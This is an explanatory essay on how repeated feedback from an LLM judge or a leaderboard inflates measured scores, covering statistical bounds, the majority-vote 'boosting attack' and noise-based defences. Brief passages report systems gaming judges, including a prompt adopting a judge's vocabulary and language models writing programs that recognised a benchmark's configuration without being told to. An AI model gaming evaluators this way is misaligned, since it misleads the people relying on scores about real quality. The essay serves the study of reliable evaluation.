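# How repeated feedback from an evaluator erodes its value as an independent check

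## What an evaluator's score measures, and how feedback changes it

Marking a language model's output by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model do it, which they call LLM-as-a-judge. They first used the scores mostly to compare finished systems, but now also use them to steer systems that are still changing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) describes pipelines that keep whichever of several outputs the judge scores highest, or that paste the judge's list of errors into the prompt and generate again. Using scores to steer a system raises a statistical problem older than language models. Once work has changed in response to a score, the next score from the same source is no longer an independent check on it.

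Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions using a prompt, and a judge scores each answer between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.75. The model receives this average, rewrites its prompt, and answers the same questions again to get a new average. By the fiftieth submission, the average has risen to 0.85. Is the model now better at answering questions of this kind?

The *generator* is the system being revised, whether the revision changes its outputs, prompt, code or weights. The *judge* is the evaluator that scores or criticises the generator's work. A *round* is one cycle of submission, feedback and possible revision. The 1,000 questions are the *reused set*, and *fresh items* are questions from the same source that have not influenced the generator. The *transcript* is all the feedback the judge has given the generator so far. In this loop, it contains forty-nine averages before the fiftieth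 submission.

A reader of the score might want to know two other things. The *population score* is the average the same judge would give a submission over all questions of the kind sampled. The *reference standard* is the measure of quality that the judge stands in for, such as careful human marking or verified correctness.

### The first score and the fiftieth

The first average is informative because the prompt existed before the questions had any influence on it. The 1,000 marks are then independent draws from one pool, and their average should land near the population score. Hoeffding's inequality says how near. In words: the average of many independent, bounded quantities rarely strays far from its expected value, and the bound on the chance of a given deviation shrinks exponentially as the number of quantities grows. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums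 of variables with any bounded ranges. For n marks between 0 and 1 it reduces to

P(|average − population score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 0.043 when n is 1,000. A first average of 0.75 therefore puts the population score between roughly 0.707 and 0.793, with at least 95% confidence. The bound is cautious because it assumes only the marks' range and independence. For right-or-wrong marks averaging 0.75, the usual normal approximation gives a smaller error of about 0.027. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

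The fiftieth average has no such guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the submission does not depend on the questions, and the fiftieth prompt depends on forty-nine earlier averages over the same questions. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard. Once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model and the test data become dependent, and the leaderboard score can keep rising while true performance stays the same.

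The loop can keep a revision that scored higher only by luck. Suppose the old and new prompts have the same population score. On a given set of 1,000 questions, one will probably score slightly higher, and if it is the new one, the loop keeps it. This is a *false promotion*, which means accepting a revision as an improvement when its population score is no better than that of the version it replaces. The next revision starts from that prompt, so gains due to luck can accumulate.

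The error doesn't necessarily accumulate. The fiftieth average might be off by 0.001 or by 0.1, but the feedback alone wouldn't show which. Competition organisers find out by scoring the final entries on a second, unused test set and comparing the results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that on the competition platform Kaggle this comparison frequently shows significant overfitting to the reused set.

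### Choosing among candidates and adapting to answers

Making fifty submissions adds only limited error if none of them depends on earlier scores. Suppose the developer writes fifty prompts in advance, scores them all on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the best. The winner's average will overstate its performance, because it won partly by luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, gives a bound on the error. For k submissions chosen independently of the data, the chance that any of the k averages misses its population value by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n). This is Hoeffding's bound summed over the k submissions. With 1,000 questions, the 95% error bound rises from 0.043 for a single prompt to about 0.062 for fifty. For a thousand prompts it is still only 0.073, because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

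That is selection. In adaptation, the candidates do not exist until the answers start coming back. Blum and Hardt define it formally as

f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

where f_t is the submission in round t, each R is a score already reported, and A is whatever procedure the generator uses to revise. The fiftieth submission is now a function of the data through the earlier scores, so Hoeffding's bound no longer controls its average. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, draw the line in the same place: correcting for many tests is easy when the full list of candidates is known and independent of the test data, and the easy correction fails once the choice of candidate depends on earlier results.

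An *adaptive query* is a question about a dataset that is chosen based on earlier answers from the same data. There are limits for adaptive queries too, and they are much tighter for plain averages.

The ceiling on selection covers only luck in the sample. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that picking the best of n outputs just once can exploit a judge's mistakes, even without feedback or learning. If the judge overrates long answers, the longest of the fifty candidates has an advantage on every set of questions, however large.

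### Two different errors in one number

So there are two things to ask about the 0.85. Would the same judge give 0.85 on questions the loop never touched? And would the answers earn 0.85 under the reference standard? A simple identity keeps the two apart:

reused-set score − reference-standard score = (reused-set score − population score) + (population score − reference-standard score)

The first bracket is the *sampling gap* and the second is the *judge error*. The identity holds by arithmetic, since the population score cancels. It is useful because the two errors look the same from inside the feedback loop.

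To see how judge error arises, take right-or-wrong marking, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out in full. Let θ be the share of answers that are truly correct. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The population score is then

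θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

In their running example, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, so the score is 0.3 + 0.6θ. This judge overrates generators with θ below 0.75 and underrates those with θ above it. At θ = 0.75, the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers balance, so the judge error is zero.

Two imaginary loops start at that point, ignoring chance variation. In loop A, the judge agrees with the reference standard on every answer. Over fifty rounds, the prompt accumulates hints that correct the answers to 100 of these 1,000 questions and help with no others. In loop B, the judge is the imperfect one described above, and the prompt comes to elicit a confident textbook style that makes wrong answers harder to catch. Accuracy stays at 0.75 while specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85.

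| | Reused-set score | Population score | Reference-standard score | Sampling gap | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops, round 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop A, round 50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Loop B, round 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |

Fresh items reveal the problem in loop A, because the same judge gives a score of about 0.75 on 1,000 new questions. Careful human marking of the original 1,000 answers would not reveal it, because 850 of those answers are correct. In loop B, fresh questions still score 0.85, and only marking by a different standard lowers the figure. Wahi makes the same point about real pipelines, where new inputs under the same biased judge can reveal memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on every case. A developer who marks one fresh set with both the judge and the reference standard can estimate both terms by subtraction.

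Fresh data has to come from the same source as the original data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks and split the resulting drop in accuracy into three parts. The first, the "adaptivity gap", is the sampling gap written for error rates. The second comes from any systematic difference between the old and new images, and the third is the ordinary chance error of the new sample. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11% to 14%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting from years of reuse was an unlikely cause, because the models kept almost the same order and those with higher original scores tended to lose less.

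### Judge error moves with the submission

Loop B depends on the judge's error rates changing as the prompt changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the error rates of the same judges on answers from two different models, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This measure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the differences were smaller, and their confidence intervals included zero. A judge's error rates therefore depend on the submission as well as the judge, so they can change when the prompt is revised.

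The standard correction, from Lee and colleagues, estimates sensitivity and specificity on a human-marked sample and inverts the formula above, so that estimated accuracy is (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). This works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, which is not the case in loop B. Applying the round 1 error rates to the round 50 score gives 0.55 / 0.6, or about 0.92, when true accuracy is 0.75, so the corrected estimate is worse than the raw score. Fiedler found a failure of this kind in real data, where error rates shared across the two models produced a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was positive.

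A large judge error can also be harmless. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. It still ranks every submission correctly, so optimising against it does no damage. The damage comes from errors that vary between submissions in a way the generator can find. In a production example that Wahi reports, one prompt revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Pass rate and precision are different measures, so the jump does not quantify judge error, but it is hard to read it as progress on the task.

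### When the judge changes as well

All of this assumes that the judge stays the same in every round. It effectively changes if its input includes the earlier drafts and its own earlier criticism, as can happen when the generator and judge share a conversation. The 0.75 in round 1 and the 0.85 in round 50 then come from different judges, so the population score and the judge error must each be specified by round. The score could rise without any change in the work if seeing the history makes the judge more lenient. Scores from different rounds are also not comparable if developers repair the judge partway through after noticing an exploit.

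A direct test is to score the same draft twice, once with the history attached and once with a clean copy of the judge. The test needs to be repeated because a judge's scores vary even on identical input. In Kim's experiment, three runs on the same input agreed exactly only 68.6% of the time, even though the judge ran at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

### Revising one output, or revising a prompt

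The effect of feedback also depends on what the loop revises. A loop can revise a single output, such as one essay, but a finished essay can't be tested on fresh items. The procedure (draft, criticise, revise seven times) can be applied to new cases. If the developer chose the procedure beforehand, its average score over a batch of new inputs is an ordinary first test with the usual Hoeffding error. The sampling gap is then a minor concern, and most of the risk comes from the judge.

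Kim ran a loop of this type in which a model converted images of tables into HTML and revised each table seven times using a judge's feedback. The reference standard, which the loop had no access to, was a fixed formula comparing each output with the correct table. On 476 financial tables, the average score on this standard fell from 0.792 for the first output to 0.772 for the last, and keeping the version the judge scored highest was worse than keeping the first. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average barely changed, and keeping the judge's highest-scored version achieved between a fifth and just over a quarter of the available improvement.

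The decline was the same size in a control run without the judge's comments, compared on the 99 tables that both runs completed, so it should not be read as exploitation of the judge. The judge's failure was that its scores did not identify the damage. Kim also notes that the formula rewards one convention for laying out tables, so part of the disagreement comes from different conventions and not from a mistake by the judge.

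Unlike a single essay, a prompt or a set of weights will be used on new inputs. If a trick that fools the judge is written into a shared prompt, it affects every later answer instead of just one essay. The sampling gap also matters here, because the prompt can become fitted to peculiarities of the reused set that don't help on other inputs. This can happen even when each round of feedback returns very little information.

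## How one-bit answers add up to a false score

A single precise score can reveal a whole test set. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) points out that if each item is a hidden bit, a query that weights the i-th item by 2^i returns an average whose binary digits list every item. Real judges don't answer such queries, but making their answers coarser is still an obvious precaution. The coarsest useful answer is one bit indicating whether the submission beat some threshold.

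One bit of feedback per round is still enough to produce a badly wrong score. Blum and Hardt show this with the boosting attack, named after boosting, the technique of combining many weak predictors into a strong one. An "attack" here is any strategy that inflates a measured score, whether or not its user means to.

Take n yes/no questions whose correct answers come from coin tosses. Nothing can beat 50% on fresh questions of this kind, so any expected accuracy above 50% is error. The judge marks perfectly, which makes the judge error zero and puts the whole excess in the sampling gap. The generator then proceeds as follows:

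1. It fills in k answer sheets at random, before it receives any feedback.
2. It submits each sheet and learns only whether the sheet scored above 50%.
3. It reverses every answer on the sheets that did not.
4. It submits one last sheet, which gives each question the answer that most of the k sheets now give it.

Blum and Hardt's version discards sheets that get fewer than half the answers right. Reversing the answers on those sheets is more efficient, because a sheet with 480 right answers out of 1,000 then has 520. They tested their version on 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for a simulated public leaderboard. The final sheet scored well above chance on the leaderboard, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

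### From a one-point edge to a ten-point error

The number of right answers on a random sheet behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. It averages n/2 and typically misses that by about √n/2 in one direction or the other. Reversal turns every shortfall into a surplus. The average size of the deviation is √(n/(2π)) answers, so the expected accuracy of a sheet after step 3 is

p = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

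With 1,000 questions that is 51.3%, or about 13 more right answers than chance would give.

Now consider one question and the k votes on it. The surplus does not favour any particular question, so each sheet answers this one correctly with probability p. The sheets are independent of each other, so the votes are too. On average, right votes outnumber wrong ones by k(2p − 1), which equals k√(2/(πn)). The chance variation in that lead has a standard deviation of about √k. As k grows, the lead grows in proportion to k and the noise only in proportion to √k. The expected lead is therefore √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above zero, and the majority is right with probability

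measured accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Every question has the same chance, so this is also the expected accuracy of the final sheet on the reused set.

For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the quantity inside Φ is 0.252 and the accuracy is 60%. For k = 1,000 it is 0.798, and the accuracy is 79%. Individual runs would scatter around these averages by a point or two. The true accuracy is 50% throughout. (Discarding the losing sheets halves the number of votes, which gives about 57% and 71%.)

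When k is small compared with n, the formula simplifies to an inflation of about √(k/n)/π. The inflation depends only on the ratio k/n, so 100 rounds on 1,000 questions inflate the score as much as 10,000 rounds on 100,000. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the inflation, until k is large enough relative to n that the growth starts to level off.

Finer feedback adds little to this attack. *Adaptive Data Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Smith and Ullman (2025), uses exact scores and weights each sheet's votes by how far its score lies from one half. With 1,000 questions and 100 rounds, this in theory raises the measured accuracy from 60% to about 62%. In their demonstration with those numbers, the overestimate was about 0.10. Rounding the scores is therefore a weak defence. Blum and Hardt's proof requires scores accurate only to within 1/√n, and Kaggle's rounding to five decimal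 places meets that condition for test sets of up to ten billion items.

### Why picking the best sheet gains so little

A generator could submit the same k random sheets and simply report the best one. For 1,000 questions, the two strategies compare like this:

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Accuracy on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
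| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

The best sheet's surplus comes entirely from its own luck. One sheet's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points here, and the best of k sheets lies only about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the average, so its score is inflated by roughly √(ln k/(2n)). To double that inflation, the generator would have to raise k to the fourth power, from 100 sheets to 100 million. The majority vote collects a small surplus from every sheet, so no sheet has to be especially lucky.

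Very little adaptivity produces this difference. The k sheets exist before any feedback arrives, and only the last submission depends on it. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) counts adaptivity by batches of queries fixed together. By that count the attack uses two batches, the minimum for any adaptive procedure. Yet the worst-case error rises from order √(log k/n) to order √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) calls this "an exponential loss in k". *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states the same contrast for yes/no queries, and it holds even when the data are uniformly random.

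The number of possible final submissions helps explain the jump. Selection ends with one of k sheets written in advance, while the majority vote ends with a sheet that depends on k bits, which can take 2^k different values. A hundred rounds can therefore lead to any of about 10^30 final sheets. Hoeffding's bound summed over the candidates depends on the logarithm of their number, which for 2^k candidates is proportional to k.

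### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew a version of this effect before machine learning leaderboards existed. In 1983 David Freedman simulated regressions in which no explanatory variable had any relation to the outcome. He kept the variables that looked significant, refitted the regression with only those variables on the same data, and found apparently significant relationships. Dwork and colleagues treat this as an early demonstration that adaptive analysis can produce false findings. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) notes that Freedman found such false discoveries to be common when there are about as many variables as data points.

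Hardt illustrates the paradox with an example about diet and blood pressure. An analyst has records of hundreds of foods, keeps those that correlate positively with blood pressure, fits a model to them and runs a standard significance test. The resulting p-value is misleading because the test doesn't account for how the analyst chose the foods.

The foods correspond to the answer sheets, the people to the questions, and blood pressure to the hidden answer key. Suppose there are 100 people and 50 foods, none of which affects blood pressure. A typical food will still show a correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative. If we reverse the sign of the foods with negative correlations, put all 50 on a common scale and add them up, the total will correlate with blood pressure at about 0.49. The best single food would reach only about 0.25. For a measure chosen in advance, the usual 5% threshold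 is about 0.20. In a new group of people, the correlations for the total and the best single food would both average zero.

Freedman's analyst sees all the data, while the generator receives only k bits. But both use the sample to choose the direction of many weak, meaningless signals, then test the combination on that same sample.

### What the attack needs from the generator

The derivation assumes that the generator can vary its answers item by item. This is possible with a list of labels, but usually not with a prompt. An instruction to check the arithmetic, for example, changes many answers at once and tends to have the same effect on fresh questions. To vary answers item by item, a prompt would have to contain something closer to a lookup table, with different behaviour for questions that differ only in incidental ways.

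Programs can do this easily. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a proof for one version of the attack, checked in the language Lean. Suppose a program can sort inputs into m equally common groups, for instance by hashing them, and can raise or lower its performance on each group by a fixed amount σ. The generator pairs the groups off. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on the first group and worse on the second, and asks whether it beats a neutral program. The answer reveals which group is larger in the reused set. The final program favours the larger group in every pair. Its gains and losses cancel exactly over the whole population, but after only m/2 one-bit comparisons, its expected score on N reused items is too high by at least (σ/8)√(m/N), provided m is no more than N/4. Gallego also found that language models wrote programs that recognised a benchmark's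 configuration, though no one had told them to game it.

Random guessing must also have a fair chance of being right. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. They tested this on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels. Their best attack used a real model's predictions to narrow down the options, and 5,000 queries inflated accuracy by about 3 points. With the same number of queries on 50,000 yes/no questions, the formula above gives 10 points. Open-ended answers are even harder to guess, but a generator can reduce each question to two options by choosing between the answers of two existing models. Allouah and Duchi (2026) did this on language-model benchmarks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*.

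What the model already knows also changes the size of the error. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of items that remain hard to classify. If a model already answers 750 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and can only guess at the other 250, the vote can inflate accuracy only on those 250. A hundred rounds would raise their measured accuracy from 50% to about 69%, which adds roughly 5 points to the overall score instead of 10.

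The vote combines every bit in the transcript, including those from sheets that lost, whereas a developer who keeps only the best version uses far fewer. Among 100 unrelated random sheets tested in turn, only about five will set a new record, and among 1,000 only seven or eight. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism reports a new score only after a clear improvement. They suggest that reuse sometimes does little harm partly because analysts who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect following this mechanism.

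The word "clearly" matters in that argument. A generator could instead start from one random sheet, change one answer per round and keep the change if the score rises at all. Each round settles one question for good, so after k rounds the measured accuracy is 1/2 + k/(2n). On 1,000 questions, that is 55% after 100 rounds, which is below the majority vote, but 100% after 1,000 rounds. This is ordinary trial and error, with no combining step at the end. It works because each edit changes one item and the judge reports a difference that small. A required margin of even half a percentage point would hide it.

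Most revisions are not that local or that well coordinated. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) notes that worst-case bounds must hold even against an analyst who deliberately looks for queries that overfit, and expects them to be extremely pessimistic for real workloads. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) tries to describe the cases in between. It models the analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each answer, limits how it can change, and derives error bounds that vary smoothly from the non-adaptive case to the fully adaptive one. The restricted class includes gradient descent in several settings, which may help explain why it overfits much less than its constant use of feedback would suggest.

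Developers can inflate a score this way without meaning to. Feldman and colleagues point out that their version of the attack, a vote weighted by measured accuracy, closely resembles standard ways of combining models. A developer who blends fifty earlier submissions according to their leaderboard scores may be trying to build a better predictor, and may well succeed, but the blend's score on that leaderboard will include some of the inflation derived here.

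## How many rounds a fixed set of items can support

A developer planning a feedback loop needs to know how wrong the score can become after a given amount of feedback, however the generator uses it. Theorists have proved several such limits, but they bound only the sampling gap, not judge error.

### Counting the possible transcripts

The simplest limit comes from counting. As in the majority vote, k bits of feedback can lead to at most 2^k different next submissions. (If the generator revises at random, fix its random choices in advance, and the count holds however they are fixed.) Someone who knew the generator's procedure could in principle list all these submissions before anyone drew the questions. Each submission on the list is independent of the questions, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Adding up the chances of failure over the whole list gives

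P(|average − population score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2^k · 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Let β be the chance of failure the developer will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n))

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the failure can be any undesirable outcome, not just a misleading average. The proof doesn't depend on the generator's ability, so a more capable generator can't exceed the bound. But it assumes that the questions influence the generator only through feedback. If the questions were in a language model's training data, the number of feedback bits understates how much information the model has about them.

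With β = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula allows 1.9 bits for 1,000 questions, so the judge can give one yes/no answer before scoring the final submission. With 10,000 questions, the judge can give 66. A set of 100 questions is too small even for a first test, because the error bound is 0.136 before any feedback. The first test requires 738 questions, and each further bit requires about 139 more. Covering every submission in the run, instead of only the last, uses just one extra bit, because there are fewer possible submissions in all the earlier rounds combined than in the last round.

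Exact scores use up the allowance much faster. An average of 1,000 right-or-wrong marks has 1,001 possible values, which is about 10 bits. Forty-nine such averages come to 488 bits and raise the error bound to 0.41, compared with 0.14 if the judge had reported only whether each new prompt beat the old one. If the fiftieth average is 0.85, the formula guarantees only that the population score is above about 0.44.

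The majority-vote attack comes close to these bounds. When k is large but still small compared with n, the formula bounds the error at about 0.59√(k/n), and the vote produces an error of about 0.32√(k/n). With 100 one-bit answers on 1,000 coin-toss questions, the bound is 0.19 and the attack achieves 0.10. Improving the formula by much more than a factor of two would therefore require further assumptions about the generator or the feedback.

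### When most rounds bring no news

The formula depends on the number of possible transcripts, which can be far smaller than the number of rounds suggests. Suppose the judge reports only whether a revision is a clear improvement, and in 100 rounds it reports at most five improvements. The transcript then consists of a list of the rounds in which they occurred. The number of possible lists is

C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,5) = 79,375,496

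where C(100,j) is the number of ways to choose j rounds out of 100. This is about 2^26, so the 100 rounds cost 26 bits instead of 100. With 10,000 questions, the error bound falls from 0.060 to 0.033.

The developer has to set the limit of five before the run and stop the feedback when the loop reaches it. Allowing a sixth improvement raises the number of histories to 1.27 billion but adds only 4 bits to the transcript. Adding detail to the reports has a larger effect. If each of the five improvements comes with the new score to two decimal places, the transcript grows by 33 bits and the bound rises to 0.047. The guarantee for Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism comes from the same kind of count.

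### Measuring information instead of counting bits

Counting treats every possible transcript as equally costly, even if some almost never occur. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace the count with mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the first quantity is the generator's choice of submission. The second is the set of scores that all its possible submissions would get on the reused set, which differ from their population scores by chance. For marks between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

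|average sampling gap| ≤ √(I / (2n))

where I is the mutual information in natural units (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69) and the average is over repetitions of the whole process with new samples.

The proof treats each possible submission separately. A submission's score has one distribution over all possible samples and another over only the samples that lead the generator to choose that submission. If the means of these distributions differ by Δ, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is at least 2nΔ². The mutual information is at least the average of these divergences over all submissions, so when the mutual information is small, the scores can't be far off on average.

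A transcript of k bits carries at most k ln 2 nats of information, so this bound is never worse than the counting formula without its ln(2/β) term, and it can be much better. Suppose each revision has a 5% chance of counting as an improvement, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Each answer then carries only 0.29 bits on average, and 100 answers carry 29 bits. Counting gives a similar figure, 26 bits, but requires a cap on the number of improvements.

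The bound also helps explain why some searches cause little bias. Russo and Zou simulated picking the largest of 1,000 noisy estimates, where only one had a true value above zero. As that true value increased, that estimate was the largest in almost every sample, so the choice depended less on noise and the bias shrank. Similarly, a prompt far better than the others will win on almost any set of questions, and its score will be nearly unbiased. A choice can also depend heavily on the data without causing bias. With normally distributed data, picking the variable with the highest sample variance doesn't bias the estimate of its mean, because the sample mean and variance are independent.

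The information revealed by feedback adds up over rounds, so Russo and Zou suggest setting a limit on the total in advance. With 10,000 questions, keeping the average gap below 0.05 allows 50 nats, or about 72 bits. Feedback has to stop when the loop reaches that limit.

This bound controls only an average, so an evaluator could reveal a great deal in a few runs and still have a low average if it revealed nothing in the rest. Dwork and colleagues show that if an outcome has probability p on fresh data, k bits of mutual information can raise its probability to k/(2 log₂(1/p)). Four bits of mutual information could turn a one-in-a-million outcome into a one-in-ten outcome, whereas a transcript that is never longer than four bits can make it at most sixteen times more likely. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes the same drawback and adds that differential privacy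 does give guarantees that hold with high probability.

### Answers that barely depend on any single item

Differential privacy began as a way to release statistics about a group of people without exposing any individual. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* applied it to overfitting. The definition compares two datasets that differ in one item. An evaluator is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible transcripts,

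P(transcript in R | first dataset) ≤ e^γ · P(transcript in R | second dataset) + δ

The number γ limits how much one item can change the probability of anything the evaluator might report, and δ allows a small exception. (Most papers write ε where this formula has γ.)

An evaluator can meet this definition by adding random noise to its scores. With 1,000 questions, changing one moves the average mark by at most 0.001. Suppose the evaluator adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e for every 0.01 of distance from the centre. Moving this curve by 0.001 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A single noisy score therefore has γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.

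Changing one question also moves the exact average by only 0.001, but without noise even that small change could produce a completely different prompt, because the generator could write one prompt if the third decimal is odd and another if it is even. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* therefore requires the probabilities of the answers to be stable, not just their values. With noise, changing one question can raise the probability of any given prompt by at most a factor of e^γ, plus δ, whatever rule turns the noisy answers into a prompt.

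Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a short proof that a prompt chosen this way must have a similar score on fresh questions. It runs as follows:

1. Take one question from the reused set, say number 17, and consider the mark that the final prompt earns on it.
2. Replace question 17 with a fresh question and run the whole loop again. Only one item has changed, so the loop produces each possible final prompt with almost the same probability as before. The expected mark on the original question 17 therefore barely changes.
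3. In this second run, the original question 17 had no influence on the prompt. It is a fresh item for that prompt, so the expected mark on it is the expected population score.
4. The same argument works for every other question, and so for the average over all of them.

The average sampling gap is therefore at most e^γ − 1 + δ, where γ and δ now describe the whole run. For γ = 0.05 and a negligible δ, the bound is about 0.051.

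So far this is also a statement about averages. To bound the chance of a bad run, Bassily and colleagues imagine many copies of the loop, each with its own reused set, and a monitor that has access to the true population scores and selects the worst submission from all the copies. The monitor uses the reused sets only through the transcripts, so it is also differentially private. If bad runs were at all common, at least one copy would probably have a bad run, and the monitor would find it. The average gap of the monitor's selection would then be large, which the stability of the process rules out.

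Shortness and privacy are separate properties of a transcript. One bit that reveals whether the model got question 17 right is as short as feedback can be but isn't private, while a noisy score printed to ten decimal places can be private despite its length. Dwork and colleagues combine the two approaches using a quantity they call max-information. An evaluator has max-information k if no transcript makes any particular dataset more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. Any bad outcome is then at most 2^k times as likely as it would be on fresh data. Max-information adds up over rounds, so a developer can use both kinds of feedback in one loop and still have a guarantee.

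### Exact scores and noisy scores

Each noisy answer reveals a small amount, γ, about the items. The simplest rule adds these amounts, giving a total of kγ after k answers. Under a sharper rule, the total grows roughly as √k when γ is small, because any one item makes the evaluator's reported answer more likely in some rounds and less likely in others, and these effects partly cancel.

This is the source of the main result on noisy feedback. Suppose the noise is about as large as the tolerance ε. Each answer then has γ of about 1/(nε), and k answers together have about √k/(nε). The sampling gap stays near ε as long as this total is below ε, which gives

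k ≈ ε⁴n² for noisy scores, compared with k ≈ ε²n for exact scores

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. Bassily and colleagues proved the first rate, improving on an earlier analysis that needed more items for the same accuracy. The second rate comes from setting the majority vote's error, which is of order √(k/n), equal to the tolerance and solving for k. At a fixed tolerance, doubling the items doubles the number of exact scores the set can support but quadruples the number of noisy ones.

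Russo and Zou use mutual information to derive the same n² limit for normally distributed scores. The noise they add grows slowly, with a standard deviation at round k of k^(1/4) times the ordinary sampling error, so by round 10,000 it is ten times that error. The noise makes each answer less accurate but keeps later answers trustworthy.

The omitted constants are very large. With 100,000 items and a tolerance of 0.05, ε⁴n² equals 62,500, but the explicit bound for normally distributed noise in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* guarantees only 55 rounds. That bound combines the best techniques available at the time.

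The table below shows how many rounds each method is guaranteed to support with a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure. The one-bit column comes from the counting formula. The fresh-batch column assumes the developer divides the items into equal batches and uses each once, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to every score. The noisy column uses the explicit bound, with the best noise level for each case.

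| Items | One-bit answers before the final score | Exact scores, each on a fresh batch | Noisy scores, each on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First score already fails | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 8 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 716 | 63 | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,208 | 504 | about 5,500 |

From 100,000 to 1,000,000 items, the number of noisy scores grows a hundredfold, consistent with the n² rule. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01 at both sizes. But at 100,000 items, noisy reuse is still slightly worse than splitting the data. At 10,000, the explicit bound can't guarantee even one noisy score, partly because its proof uses a weak inequality to control the chance of failure. *Guaranteed Validity* notes that later work improved this part of the bound but didn't much change the comparison with less pessimistic methods. At ten million items, noisy scores would overtake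 one-bit answers, supporting about 440,000 rounds compared with 72,000.

One-bit answers look best at realistic sizes, but they show the generator only whether a submission passed a threshold. A fresh batch gives a usable score in every round.

Submitting many candidates at once also reduces the number of items needed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* describes an efficient method that needs about r log m/ε² items to answer m queries in r batches, where each batch depends only on the results of earlier ones. Ten batches of 1,000 prompts therefore need far fewer items than 10,000 prompts revised one at a time. This guarantee comes from the way the method answers queries. Batching alone does not make exact averages safe, since the majority vote needs only two batches.

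### Why no method does much better

The n² rate is close to the limit for computationally efficient methods. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no such method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries using n items. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order n², which matches what noisy answers achieve. Both results assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

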